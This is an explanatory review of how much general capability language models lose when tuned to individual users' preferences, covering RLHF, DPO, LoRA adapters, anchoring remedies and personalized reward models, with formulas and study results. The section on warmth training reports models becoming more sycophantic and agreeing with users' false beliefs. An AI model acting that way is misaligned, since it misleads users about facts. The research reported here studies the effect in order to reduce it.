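# The Alignment Tax of Personalization: How Much General Capability Is Lost When Language Models Are Tuned to Individual Preferences

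## What the alignment tax is and how it is measured

The alignment tax is the loss of general capability that comes with training or prompting a language model to behave as people prefer. A language model first learns to reason, recall facts and write code by training on a very large body of text. Its developers then adjust it to follow instructions, keep a civil tone and refuse to help with crimes, and the adjusted model scores lower than the original on some tests. When the preferences belong to one user or one kind of user, the loss is called a personalization tax, a term also used in research on reward models (explained below).

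Suppose someone tells a chat assistant to keep every answer to one sentence. For the capital of Peru this does no harm. Later the same person asks how to split a restaurant bill among five people, two of whom drank no wine, with 12 percent service on top. Language models often reach the right figure by writing out the steps, and one sentence leaves little room for steps. The assistant gives a number straight off, and the number is more likely to be wrong. The user asked for a style and lost some arithmetic. (A model that does its working on a separate scratchpad before answering may escape, provided the preference doesn't shorten the scratchpad as well.)

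*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the simplest formula, which takes the score on a set of general tests before alignment and subtracts the score after it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction but sets the tax to zero whenever the score goes up. Keeping the sign is more informative, since alignment sometimes raises scores. The tax also depends on which model counts as "before". Personalization usually begins with a chat model that has already been aligned once, so any personalization tax adds to what the model lost earlier. From here on, "starting model" means the model just before personalization.

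### From a prompt to reinforcement learning

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of the tax. The researchers wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an invented assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They then ran the same models with and without this "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt in front of each request. On two tests of writing Python functions, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, there was a small tax that was about the same at every model size, but the formatting of the passages affected the score much more than the prompt did. The researchers also trained models to respond as if the prompt were present when it was absent, and found a small tax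 on Lambada for these models too.

OpenAI put human preferences into InstructGPT's weights in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to a single request. The team split each ranking into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same request with the preferred one marked. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes in a request and a response and outputs a score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two of them matches the log-odds that a person would pick one response over the other. Finally, the language model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement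 learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model trained hard enough against it can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty and maximized

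reward − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its response, p_old is the probability that the model gave to the same response before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Hence the name "KL penalty".

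The contractors greatly preferred the resulting models. But scores fell on reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP tests), on choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and on French-to-English translation. A stronger KL penalty reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better. It removed most of the loss and raised the HellaSwag score above the original GPT-3's, though the other three scores were still lower. Ouyang and colleagues cared about this loss because developers may not adopt an alignment method with a high tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeats the argument and counts the difficulty of implementing a method as part of its tax. The incentive to keep the tax low works less well with personalization, because a developer can compare benchmark scores, but a user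 who sets a preference never sees the answers they would have received without it.

The size of the tax depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 3 billion parameters over successive rounds of RLHF. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell too. The researchers tried many remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small adapter of added low-rank matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters suit personalization because a service can store one per user. In these experiments LoRA reduced the tax, but like the other remedies it also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF gave the best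 trade-off between reward and tax.

### What newer work has found about the general tax

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair it computes

m = log[p_new(chosen) / p_old(chosen)] − log[p_new(rejected) / p_old(rejected)]

and changes the weights so as to minimize −log σ(βm), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, always counted from the starting model, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to it.

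Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used DPO to make two chat models more harmless. The average score over five general tests fell by 5.42 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.49 for Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained on only the 5 percent of pairs that their method rated least risky, the losses shrank to 0.93 and 0.13. Much of this improvement comes from training on less data, since training on a random 5 percent lowered the averages by only 1.08 and 0.70. But the selected pairs taught the preference better. On Llama, accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses rose by 10.8 points with the selected pairs, compared with 7.0 for the random pairs.

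In a side experiment relevant to personal taste, Kim and colleagues sorted pairs of responses into five groups by difference in length and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on the pairs closest in length lost 0.38 points and the one trained on the pairs furthest apart lost 2.19, with the loss rising unevenly across the groups in between. When lengths differ a lot, m mostly reflects the number of tokens and carries little information about quality, but training on these pairs still changes the weights. A user who likes short answers will tend to produce pairs like these. The experiment did not train on any single user's taste, so applying its result to personalization is a guess, though it can be tested.

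The largest recent losses come from teaching refusals to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Its average on three hard science and mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 56.3 when the refusals came with long reasoning, and to 32.5 when they came with one short, stock line of reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, saw a steeper fall in a 7-billion-parameter model, from 57.8 to 18.5. When they had the model reword the same refusals before training on them, the average was 48.7, and the safety score dropped only from 99.5 to 96.3. Most of the loss therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the training text. Both teams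 trained harshly, making five passes over safety data alone.

Gentler training can bring the average loss close to zero. Sun and colleagues mixed mathematics and code into their safety training and removed the part of each safety update that conflicted with the reasoning update. The average score fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for their 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 for their 14-billion-parameter model. The extra mathematics and code may have offset some of the loss, since the starting models had not been trained on them. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 30 combinations of model and training method in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Instruction tuning, and reasoning training that began from a base model, improved mathematics but caused low to moderate forgetting, which was worst for culture and factual knowledge.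 Weight averaging, the best remedy in Lin and colleagues' tests, did not reliably reduce forgetting.

So the general tax is real but depends heavily on the training recipe, and a careful developer can avoid most of it. The evidence is less settled on whether distance from the starting model predicts the tax. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught models new tasks and found that KL divergence from the starting model accounted for much of the variation in forgetting (R² of 0.71 in language models). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and describes cases where a larger divergence did not mean more forgetting. Both papers concern new skills. For preferences, Kim and colleagues found that the riskier pairs were those that the starting model already ranked the way people did. Further training on these pairs teaches the model little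 but still changes its weights.

### Where a preference can go

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for tailoring a model to one person's preferences by whether they act during training or when the model answers.

A developer can train a user's preferences into the model's weights, for instance by training an adapter for each user. Without training, the developer can supply the preferences at answering time in a prefix, which is text about the user placed before the request, such as a name, a list of likes and dislikes, a profile, or old conversations. The developer can also apply the preferences during decoding. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and a reward model or a second language model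 can shift those probabilities toward what the user likes. Changing the probabilities this way doesn't change the weights, but it adds computation to every answer.

Many systems combine two of these by training one shared model on many users' preference pairs, with a prefix on each request to show whose preferences apply. When such a model does badly on a mathematics test, the cause may be the training, the prefix, or the combination of the two.

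### Four conditions

To separate these causes, a researcher has to run the same test on the starting model and the tuned model, each with and without the prefix. The invented scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | 66 |
| Tuned model | 69 | 64 |

The total loss is the distance from the starting model without a prefix to the tuned model with one: 70 − 64 = 6 points. The tuned model without its prefix lies on the way, and splits the loss in two:

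(70 − 69) + (69 − 64) = 1 + 5

The 1 point is the loss from the changed weights, which remains even when the tuned model runs without a prefix. The prefix adds the other 5 points. The two losses always add up to the total because the middle score cancels. In this example, a service that dropped the prefix for mathematics questions would recover 5 of the 6 points without retraining. The WikiPersonas experiments, discussed later, carry out this removal on real models. If the tuned model had scored 65 without its prefix, dropping the prefix would recover only 1 point, and only different training could recover the rest.

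The fourth score, for the starting model with the prefix, measures how the prefix affects a model that hasn't been trained to respond to it. That score is 66, so the prefix lowers performance by 4 points before tuning and by 5 after. Since most of the 5-point loss was there before tuning, a shorter or better-worded prefix would be worth trying. If the starting model had scored 70 with the prefix, all 5 points would have come from how tuning taught the model to respond to it. Prompting alone also scores 2 points higher than tuning plus prompting, which gives 64, so the tuned model has to please the user noticeably more for tuning to be worthwhile.

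Few studies measure every cell of the table. Askell and colleagues cover the top row by comparing scores with and without their prompt, while InstructGPT and Lin and colleagues cover the left column. Detecting small differences also requires many test questions. On a 500-question test, the standard error of a score near 70 is about 2 points, so the 1-point loss that remains in the weights in the example could be noise.

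### What the tests count as capability

"General capability" means whatever the researchers chose to test. Kim and colleagues' five tests are fairly typical: MMLU for factual knowledge across school and university subjects, ARC-Challenge for science reasoning, GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for code and IFEval for following instructions. Some studies also test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Huang and colleagues treated refusal as the aim of training and measured the loss in reasoning, but tuning a model to a user's preferences might weaken refusal, so these studies count it among the capabilities at risk.

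An average over such tests can hide a large drop on one of them. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.68 points on average, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73. Small gains on three of the other four tests offset a little under half of that drop, and the rest was averaged over five tests. A single test's score can also hide losses. A model that goes from 70 right answers in 100 to 69 may have lost one answer, or it may have lost ten and gained nine. Harmon and colleagues therefore count each question that flips from right to wrong. When the change is a preference added to the prompt, the breakage rate is the number of these flips divided by the number of questions the model originally got right. In the second case, that is 10 out of 70, or 14 percent, although the score fell by only one point.

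Guessing distorts these counts. Harmon and colleagues point out that if two models guess at random on yes-or-no questions, about a quarter of the answers will flip from right to wrong, even though neither model has any relevant knowledge. Guessing also hides part of a real loss. If a model loses the ability to answer eight questions with four options each, it will still get about two right by chance, so its score will drop by about six instead of eight.

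The measured tax also depends on how answers are scored. One common way to score a multiple-choice question is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without having it write an answer. Another is to let the model write freely and then extract the answer from its text. Free writing gives a preference more ways to lower the score, because it can cut the working short or put the answer in a form that the grading script misses. Harmon and colleagues saw the second problem in models specialized for programming, which could answer a plain question about a president and then run on into code, making the intended answer hard to extract. Points lost this way reflect format, and the model may still have the knowledge. The one-sentence rule from the restaurant bill would probably have no effect on a test that only compares the probabilities of options, but it could lower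 the score a lot on a test where the model has to work the problem out in writing.

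## Experiments that train a separate model for each preference

The simplest way to put a preference into a model's weights is to train one copy of the model for each preference. Each copy runs without a prefix, so any drop in its test scores comes from the change to its weights. In *BAPO*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) trained copies of one model for ten different preferences and tested what each copy had lost.

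### Ten copies of Phi-3-mini

The starting model was Phi-3-mini, a chat model with 3.8 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce example responses) and DPO. Six of the preferences were styles from the Personalized Soups (P-Soups) dataset, which form three opposing pairs: elementary school level versus PhD level, concise versus fully detailed, and friendly and witty versus unfriendly. The other four came from the Domain Specific Preference (DSP) dataset, which has answers in the styles of academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art.

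In DSP, each of 13,000 prompts has five responses, one for each of four domains and one plain. To train the literature model, the researchers marked the literary response as chosen and paired it with each of the other four, which gave 52,000 preference pairs. P-Soups gave nearly as many pairs for each style, with GPT-4 standing in for the user. The researchers then used DPO to train a LoRA adapter for each preference, with one pass over the pairs. Few real users would rate tens of thousands of responses, so the experiment shows the effect of heavy training toward a simple, artificial taste.

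These are the average scores after DPO, in percent:

| Test | Starting model | Six styles (P-Soups) | Four domains (DSP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social common sense) | 72.0 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 79.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 47.7 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 62.7 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | 55.4 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Helpfulness | 84.7 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
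| Harmlessness | 89.7 | 87.9 | 91.8 |
| Honesty | 80.3 | 76.0 | 80.7 |

Most of the losses are small, and some scores rose. The last three rows come from a test by Askell and colleagues, in which the model should give the better of two responses the higher probability. The honesty part has only 61 questions, so a drop of 4.3 points means two or three more mistakes per copy. The gains on MMLU are uncertain too. On social sciences, the standard deviation across the six styles was 8.4 points, nearly three times the average gain. These spreads are across different preferences, so they don't measure how much a score would change if the researchers trained the same preference twice.

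The averages hide differences between preferences. The concise style lowered the humanities score substantially, more than the friendly style did. Friendliness did more damage to honesty, which the academic preference improved. On ScienceQA, the literature copy lost much more than the academic one. An example from Lee and colleagues shows how a literary style can displace a fact. When asked how much water to put into a melon to make a watermelon, Phi-3-mini answers that this is impossible because they are different fruits, while the literature copy recommends, in verse, a cup of water for every pound of melon.

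The researchers also trained on the same pairs with other methods, including IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error so that training aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses instead of an ever larger one. With IPO, the ARC-Challenge science score fell from 81.9 to 51.2 for the styles and to 19.8 for the domains, the latter below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The style copies still ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in 89.6 percent of held-out pairs, so a model can evidently learn a preference while its test scores fall sharply. DPO did little harm with the same pairs, so the drop more likely came from a badly chosen IPO setting than from the preferences themselves.

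Some entries in the paper's tables look like copying errors, so no conclusion should depend on them. Phi-3-mini's starting score on CommonsenseQA, another test of common sense, is 46.0, the same as the score listed for Gemma-2B. If that score were correct, DPO on the style preferences would have added more than 22 points. In the DSP results, two methods (IPO and DPOP) have identical scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The knowledge scores for a third method, ORPO, and their standard deviations are nearly the same on both datasets, although one set of scores averages six preferences and the other four.

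### How DPO can make a good answer less likely

DPO's loss depends on m, which is the change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected response's. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 20. Then

m = (−2) − (−20) = 18

loss = −log σ(0.1 × 18) = 0.153

Before training, m was 0 and the loss was −log σ(0) = 0.693. The loss has dropped by more than three quarters, but the model is now about seven times less likely to write the response the user preferred. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) calls this "probability displacement" and describes how DPO tends to push the probabilities of both responses toward zero. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the probability taken from these two must go to other responses, and the loss doesn't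 control which ones.

The starting model's original answer is usually neither the chosen nor the rejected response, so it doesn't appear in m. Lee and colleagues tracked the probability of this original answer during training. In the style runs, the chosen responses quickly became more likely and then leveled off, so these runs were less extreme than the example above. But the original answers became less likely along with the rejected ones. A larger β can't directly prevent this, because it only affects how far the chosen and rejected responses move. A plain answer probably shares a lot of wording with the rejected responses (in DSP, one of them is itself a plain answer), so training that makes those responses less likely is likely to do the same to the plain answer.

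A preference for short answers adds the length problem that Kim and colleagues found. They split m into two parts:

m = r × (L_chosen − L_rejected) + (r_chosen − r_rejected) × L

r_chosen and r_rejected are the average changes in log-probability per token in each response, and r is their mean. L_chosen and L_rejected are the lengths in tokens, and L is their mean. Suppose the chosen response has 40 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and training lowers the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1. The second part is then zero, and m = −0.1 × (40 − 200) = 16. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.184, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better written. For a user who likes long answers, making both responses more likely lowers the loss in the same way. This effect of length might explain why the concise copy of Phi-3-mini lost more on the humanities than the friendly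 one, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that. It is less likely that the concise copy lost more because it wrote out less of its reasoning, since MMLU questions usually require only a letter.

### Anchoring a model to its original answers

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to have the starting model answer every training prompt first, and then penalize the copy whenever that original answer becomes less likely:

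anchor loss = max(0, log[p_old(original) / p_new(original)])

total loss = DPO loss + λ × anchor loss

They set λ to 5. Suppose the original answer's log-probability has fallen by 3 in the first example above. The anchor loss is 3, so the total loss is 0.153 + 5 × 3 = 15.153. A copy that separates the two responses by only m = 10 but leaves the original answer's probability unchanged has a total loss of 0.313, so training now strongly favors that copy. The anchor loss is zero if the original answer becomes more likely.

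For the style preferences, anchoring brought SIQA back up to 71.6 and honesty to 80.6. It raised ScienceQA to 81.0, above the starting model, while harmlessness stayed at 87.9. The losses also varied less between preferences, with the standard deviation on ScienceQA falling from 2.1 to 0.6. By the researchers' measure, the anchored copies also learned the preferences better, ranking the chosen response first in 97.8 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 93.2 percent for DPO. But this measure only checks how a model ranks two existing responses, so it is weak evidence of whether a user would like what the model writes. The copies trained with IPO also did fairly well on it.

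Much of the recovery may not require the original answer. DPOP, a version of DPO that penalizes drops in the chosen response's probability, scored 70.8 on SIQA, 80.6 on ScienceQA and 79.2 on honesty. Anchoring beat DPOP on honesty by about one question. Anchoring helped Gemma-2B very little. The model's average for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty fell from 67.4 to 63.9 with DPO on the style preferences, and to 64.2 with anchoring.

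But protecting the chosen response doesn't always prevent damage. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a LoRA adapter on questions about company filings. In most of the pairs, the chosen response was a long, analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened answer without numbers or dates. Yuan's version of DPO averages log-probabilities over tokens to cancel out length and adds a term to keep the chosen response likely. The term appeared to work, since chosen responses stayed close to their original probabilities and more than 96 percent of the growth in m came from suppressing the rejected ones.

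Yuan trained the model eight times and tested three tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from a filing, 3.52 points at writing a structured request to a software tool, and 30 points at sorting questions by replying with one of five labels. The preference data had no examples of the sorting task, and its bare labels are very different from long analytical prose. Yuan didn't train a version without the extra term, so it's unclear how much larger the losses would have been without it. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 61.6 percent because the model wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accuracy was 98.8 percent when the scoring accepted both forms.

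The size of the adapter also affects forgetting. LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. Lee and colleagues found that higher ranks led to more forgetting of both knowledge and general alignment, though anchoring reduced the effect. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained models on legal text and found that higher ranks improved legal performance but also increased forgetting. A service that stores one adapter per user can limit forgetting by using a low rank, but the adapter will learn less about the user.

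Lee and colleagues admit that anchoring has a similar limit, because it can block a preference that conflicts with the original answer. Their example is a user who likes humor that may be harmful. If the original answer is harmless, the penalty keeps that answer likely and works against the style the user wants. They also warn that a bias in the starting model can carry over to the personalized one.

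### Training models to be warm

Friendliness made Phi-3-mini less honest on a very small test, and a much larger experiment found a related effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly. The figures below come from the revised version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), which added a third model to two of the controls.

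The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in the voice of a caring friend, with instructions to keep every fact. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten responses. For all but GPT-4o, they used LoRA adapters with a rank of only 8.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for the model and the test, the average increase was 7.43 points, from original error rates of 4 to 35 percent. The abstract's "10 to 30 percentage points" is a poor summary of these results for plain questions, but the average gap did exceed 10 points when the user mentioned feeling sad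 (11.9), stated a false belief (11), or did so while expressing an emotion (12.1).

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks on the cause:

- **General ability and refusals.** Scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. (Refusals may not always survive personalization. Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, warn that training on even harmless user data can gradually weaken them.)
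- **Length.** The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- **Cold training.** The researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and neutral. Compared with the original models, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.
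- **Prompting.** Asking three of the models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The cold training is the most informative check because it shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the errors, although warm and cold text may differ in ways other than warmth. A developer who ran only MMLU and GSM8K would have noticed almost nothing wrong. Those results suggest that the larger models kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

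Like Lee and colleagues, this study found that a friendly manner reduces honesty or accuracy. Different training methods can explain why the concise copy of Phi-3-mini lost knowledge and the cold models mostly didn't. The cold models had supervised fine-tuning on concise answers, which has no long rejected response to suppress, so DPO's length shortcut can't arise.

### Why some tuning methods forget less

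The warmth training had no rejected responses, so displacement under DPO can't explain its errors either. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that copying someone's style can cause wrong answers even when every example is correct. In their simplified model, several phrases mean "yes" and several mean "no", and the model answers with the highest-scoring phrase. Each phrase's score is the sum of a meaning score and a style score.

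Suppose the right answer is "no", and meaning adds 1.2 to the score of every "no" phrase and 1.0 to the score of every "yes" phrase. Suppose also that the training examples come from a teacher who has a favorite way of saying yes but no favorite way of saying no. If training adds 0.5 to the favorite "yes" phrase, that phrase scores 1.5 and the model gives the wrong answer. Warm writing may well have stronger habits for agreeing than for disagreeing, which would fit the extra errors when users state false beliefs. This is only a guess, because the proof covers a simple linear classifier.

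In the same model, reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness doesn't change the style scores and causes no errors. Personalization can't use this solution directly, because its reward has to include the user's style preferences.

A second advantage of reinforcement learning is that it trains on the model's own responses, which usually keeps the model closer to where it started. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this with the two directions of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning averages over the training examples, so it penalizes the model for giving a low probability to any text in them, even if the wording is very different from the model's own. Reinforcement learning averages over responses the model generates, so it can raise the reward by making some of them more common and others rarer.

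Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether forgetting is reduced by training on the model's own text or by using bad examples. They compared four methods on science questions. The two that trained on the model's own responses caused less forgetting, whether or not they used wrong answers as negative examples. SimPO, a relative of DPO that trained on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* adds that the responses don't have to be completely fresh. Having the model write a new batch at the start of each pass through the data can be enough to reduce forgetting.

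P-Soups and DSP date from 2023, before Phi-3-mini existed, so the copies of Phi-3-mini learned entirely from text it hadn't written. A service could instead have the starting model write several answers and let the user choose among them. The work on new skills suggests this should reduce forgetting, but none of the preference experiments described here used this method.

Thede and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about DPO. They measured forgetting across a wide range of abilities as a percentage of each model's original score. Forgetting averaged about 2.5 percent for DPO on fixed pairs and 12.7 percent for supervised fine-tuning, and the difference remained when they matched the training conditions. The two results are compatible because Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods at the same level of success on the new task, while Thede and colleagues gave each method one pass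 through its data, so DPO may have changed the models less. DPO also compares the new model with the starting model, which limits how far the new model moves, and SimPO lacks this comparison.

Tastes also change, so a service might train the same copy again on newer preferences. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies DPO on several preferences in a row. The effect on earlier preferences ranged from partial loss to improvement, depending on how the preferences were related, the order in which they were trained and how strong the training signal was. The paper measured how well models kept their earlier preferences, so it doesn't show how repeated training affects knowledge.

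### Newer and larger models

The largest model Lee and colleagues tested was Phi-3-mini. The best evidence on newer and larger models comes from Thede and colleagues, who trained seven models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. They found no consistent link between size and forgetting, and the model's family often mattered more. DPO caused mild losses on average, but some were larger. Performance across languages fell by around 9 percent in the worst-affected families, and Llama models became 7.1 percent worse at refusing unsafe requests. The training data mixed general material with legal or medical material, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of tuning a model to one user's preferences.

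A large model can also lose abilities that the usual tests don't measure. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 percent higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 16.4 percent lower on tests in other languages. In the warmth study, only the smallest model scored lower on MMLU, but all five, including GPT-4o, made more mistakes in conversation. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest model in any of these experiments, Qwen3.5-4B, is also one of the smallest.

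## Reward models tuned to individual users

A service can also tune the reward model that trains the chat model or chooses among its answers, instead of the chat model itself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, introduced the term "personalization tax" for what a reward model loses when it is tuned to individual users. They tuned reward models to single users, then checked whether the models still scored correct code above buggy code and refusals above harmful answers.

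### Fitting a reward model to one user

To fit a reward model to one user, a developer trains it on that user's preference pairs alone and minimizes

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where the two r's are the scores the model gives to the two responses. This is the usual loss for reward models, and only the choice of pairs makes the result personal.

Dong and colleagues compared these individual models with seven alternatives. Two are not personalized: an existing reward model with no further tuning, and a pooled model trained on everyone's pairs. Three use a shared model with an added input that represents the user: a user number before the request, a vector learned for each user, or a vector inferred from the user's pairs. Another adds a small network that learns to predict preferences from a few examples. The last puts the user's three most relevant past pairs into a chat model's prompt.

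They ran all eight on three datasets. In TL;DR, five people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users. P-Soups uses the six opposing styles from the Phi-3-mini experiments. The learned vectors predicted preferences best, with accuracies of 88 percent on Personal-LLM, 86 on P-Soups and 68 on TL;DR. In the same order, a separate model for each user reached 86, 80 and 62 percent, and a single pooled model reached 74, 49 and 64, so separate models were no better than the pooled one on TL;DR.

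### How much the users disagreed

Differences between the datasets help explain these results. A pair is contested if any user disagrees with the others, and strongly contested if at least 30 percent of users disagree with the majority.

| | Contested pairs | Strongly contested pairs | Majority vote matches a given user | Room for personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 41–49 points |
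| Personal-LLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 7–67 points |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | 3–9 points |

The most personalization can add is the gap between how well a shared model can serve a user and how consistent that user is. The last column estimates this gap by treating the majority vote as the best possible shared model. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so a model could match them 100 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues think people are unlikely to be more than 90 percent consistent, which leaves little to gain on TL;DR. The range for Personal-LLM is wide partly because the majority vote matches one user only a third of the time.

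### The tax test

To measure the tax, the researchers took a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning, tuned it on each dataset, and scored it on RewardBench before and after. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 3,000 requests, each with a better and a worse response. The reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing earns 50 percent. The Chat section pairs thorough, correct answers with weaker ones, and Chat Hard uses trick questions and subtler differences. The Safety section mostly rewards refusing harmful requests, but it also has 250 harmless requests that only sound dangerous, where the model should prefer an answer. The Reasoning section pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to math problems with a model's wrong ones.

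| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92 | 84 | 96 | 60 |
| TL;DR, individual | 93 | 84 | 97 | 62 |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87 | 83 | 95 | 58 |
| Personal-LLM, individual | 88 | 83 | 94 | 55 |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83 | 75 | 91 | 47 |
| P-Soups, individual | 82 | 77 | 76 | 58 |
| P-Soups, pooled | 70 | 58 | 65 | 49 |

The paper's introduction describes the tax as "up to a 20% decline on safety and reasoning benchmarks". But for the individual models, the 20-point drop was in Chat, while safety fell by at most 10 points and reasoning by at most 7.

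Some of the Chat drop probably reflects users' preferences rather than lost capability. A reward model that has correctly learned that its user likes short answers will be marked wrong on many pairs where the thorough answer is better. If the concise user's model failed every Chat pair and the other five were unaffected, the average over the six P-Soups users would fall by 16 points. The losses in safety and reasoning are harder to explain this way, since a preference for any of the six styles is not a reason to prefer buggy code.

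The pooled models did worse than the individual ones in every column. On P-Soups, pooling lowered the reasoning score by 26 points, and the model learned nothing about its users. The name "personalization tax" is therefore a little misleading here, because training on these pairs caused the loss and separating them by user reduced it.

### Does disagreement predict the tax?

When users disagree about a pair of responses, any starting model that favors one response is wrong for some of them, and those users' individual models have to change more. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores (the user's choice minus the other response) has magnitude 1 − σ(gap). If the starting model already favors the user's choice by 2, the magnitude is 0.12. If it favors the other response by 2, the magnitude is 0.88, about seven times as large. The features that have to change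 may also be the ones that helped the model recognize good answers in general.

Pooling users' preferences creates a different problem, because when users are evenly split between two responses, the average loss is lowest when both get the same score. Training on many such pairs teaches the model to stop distinguishing between responses, possibly including correct and buggy code. This would explain the collapse on P-Soups, but Dong and colleagues didn't test it.

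The data fit the prediction only loosely. Ranking the datasets by their share of contested pairs gives the predicted order, but ranking them by their share of strongly contested pairs doesn't, because TL;DR has a larger share than Personal-LLM. TL;DR is also a weak test, because tuning produced neither a tax nor personalization in this experiment. Its individual models predicted preferences with 65 percent accuracy both before and after tuning. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. On TL;DR, the pooled model scored 87 on safety and the model that was also given a user number scored 93, although both were trained on the same pairs and neither learned much about the users.

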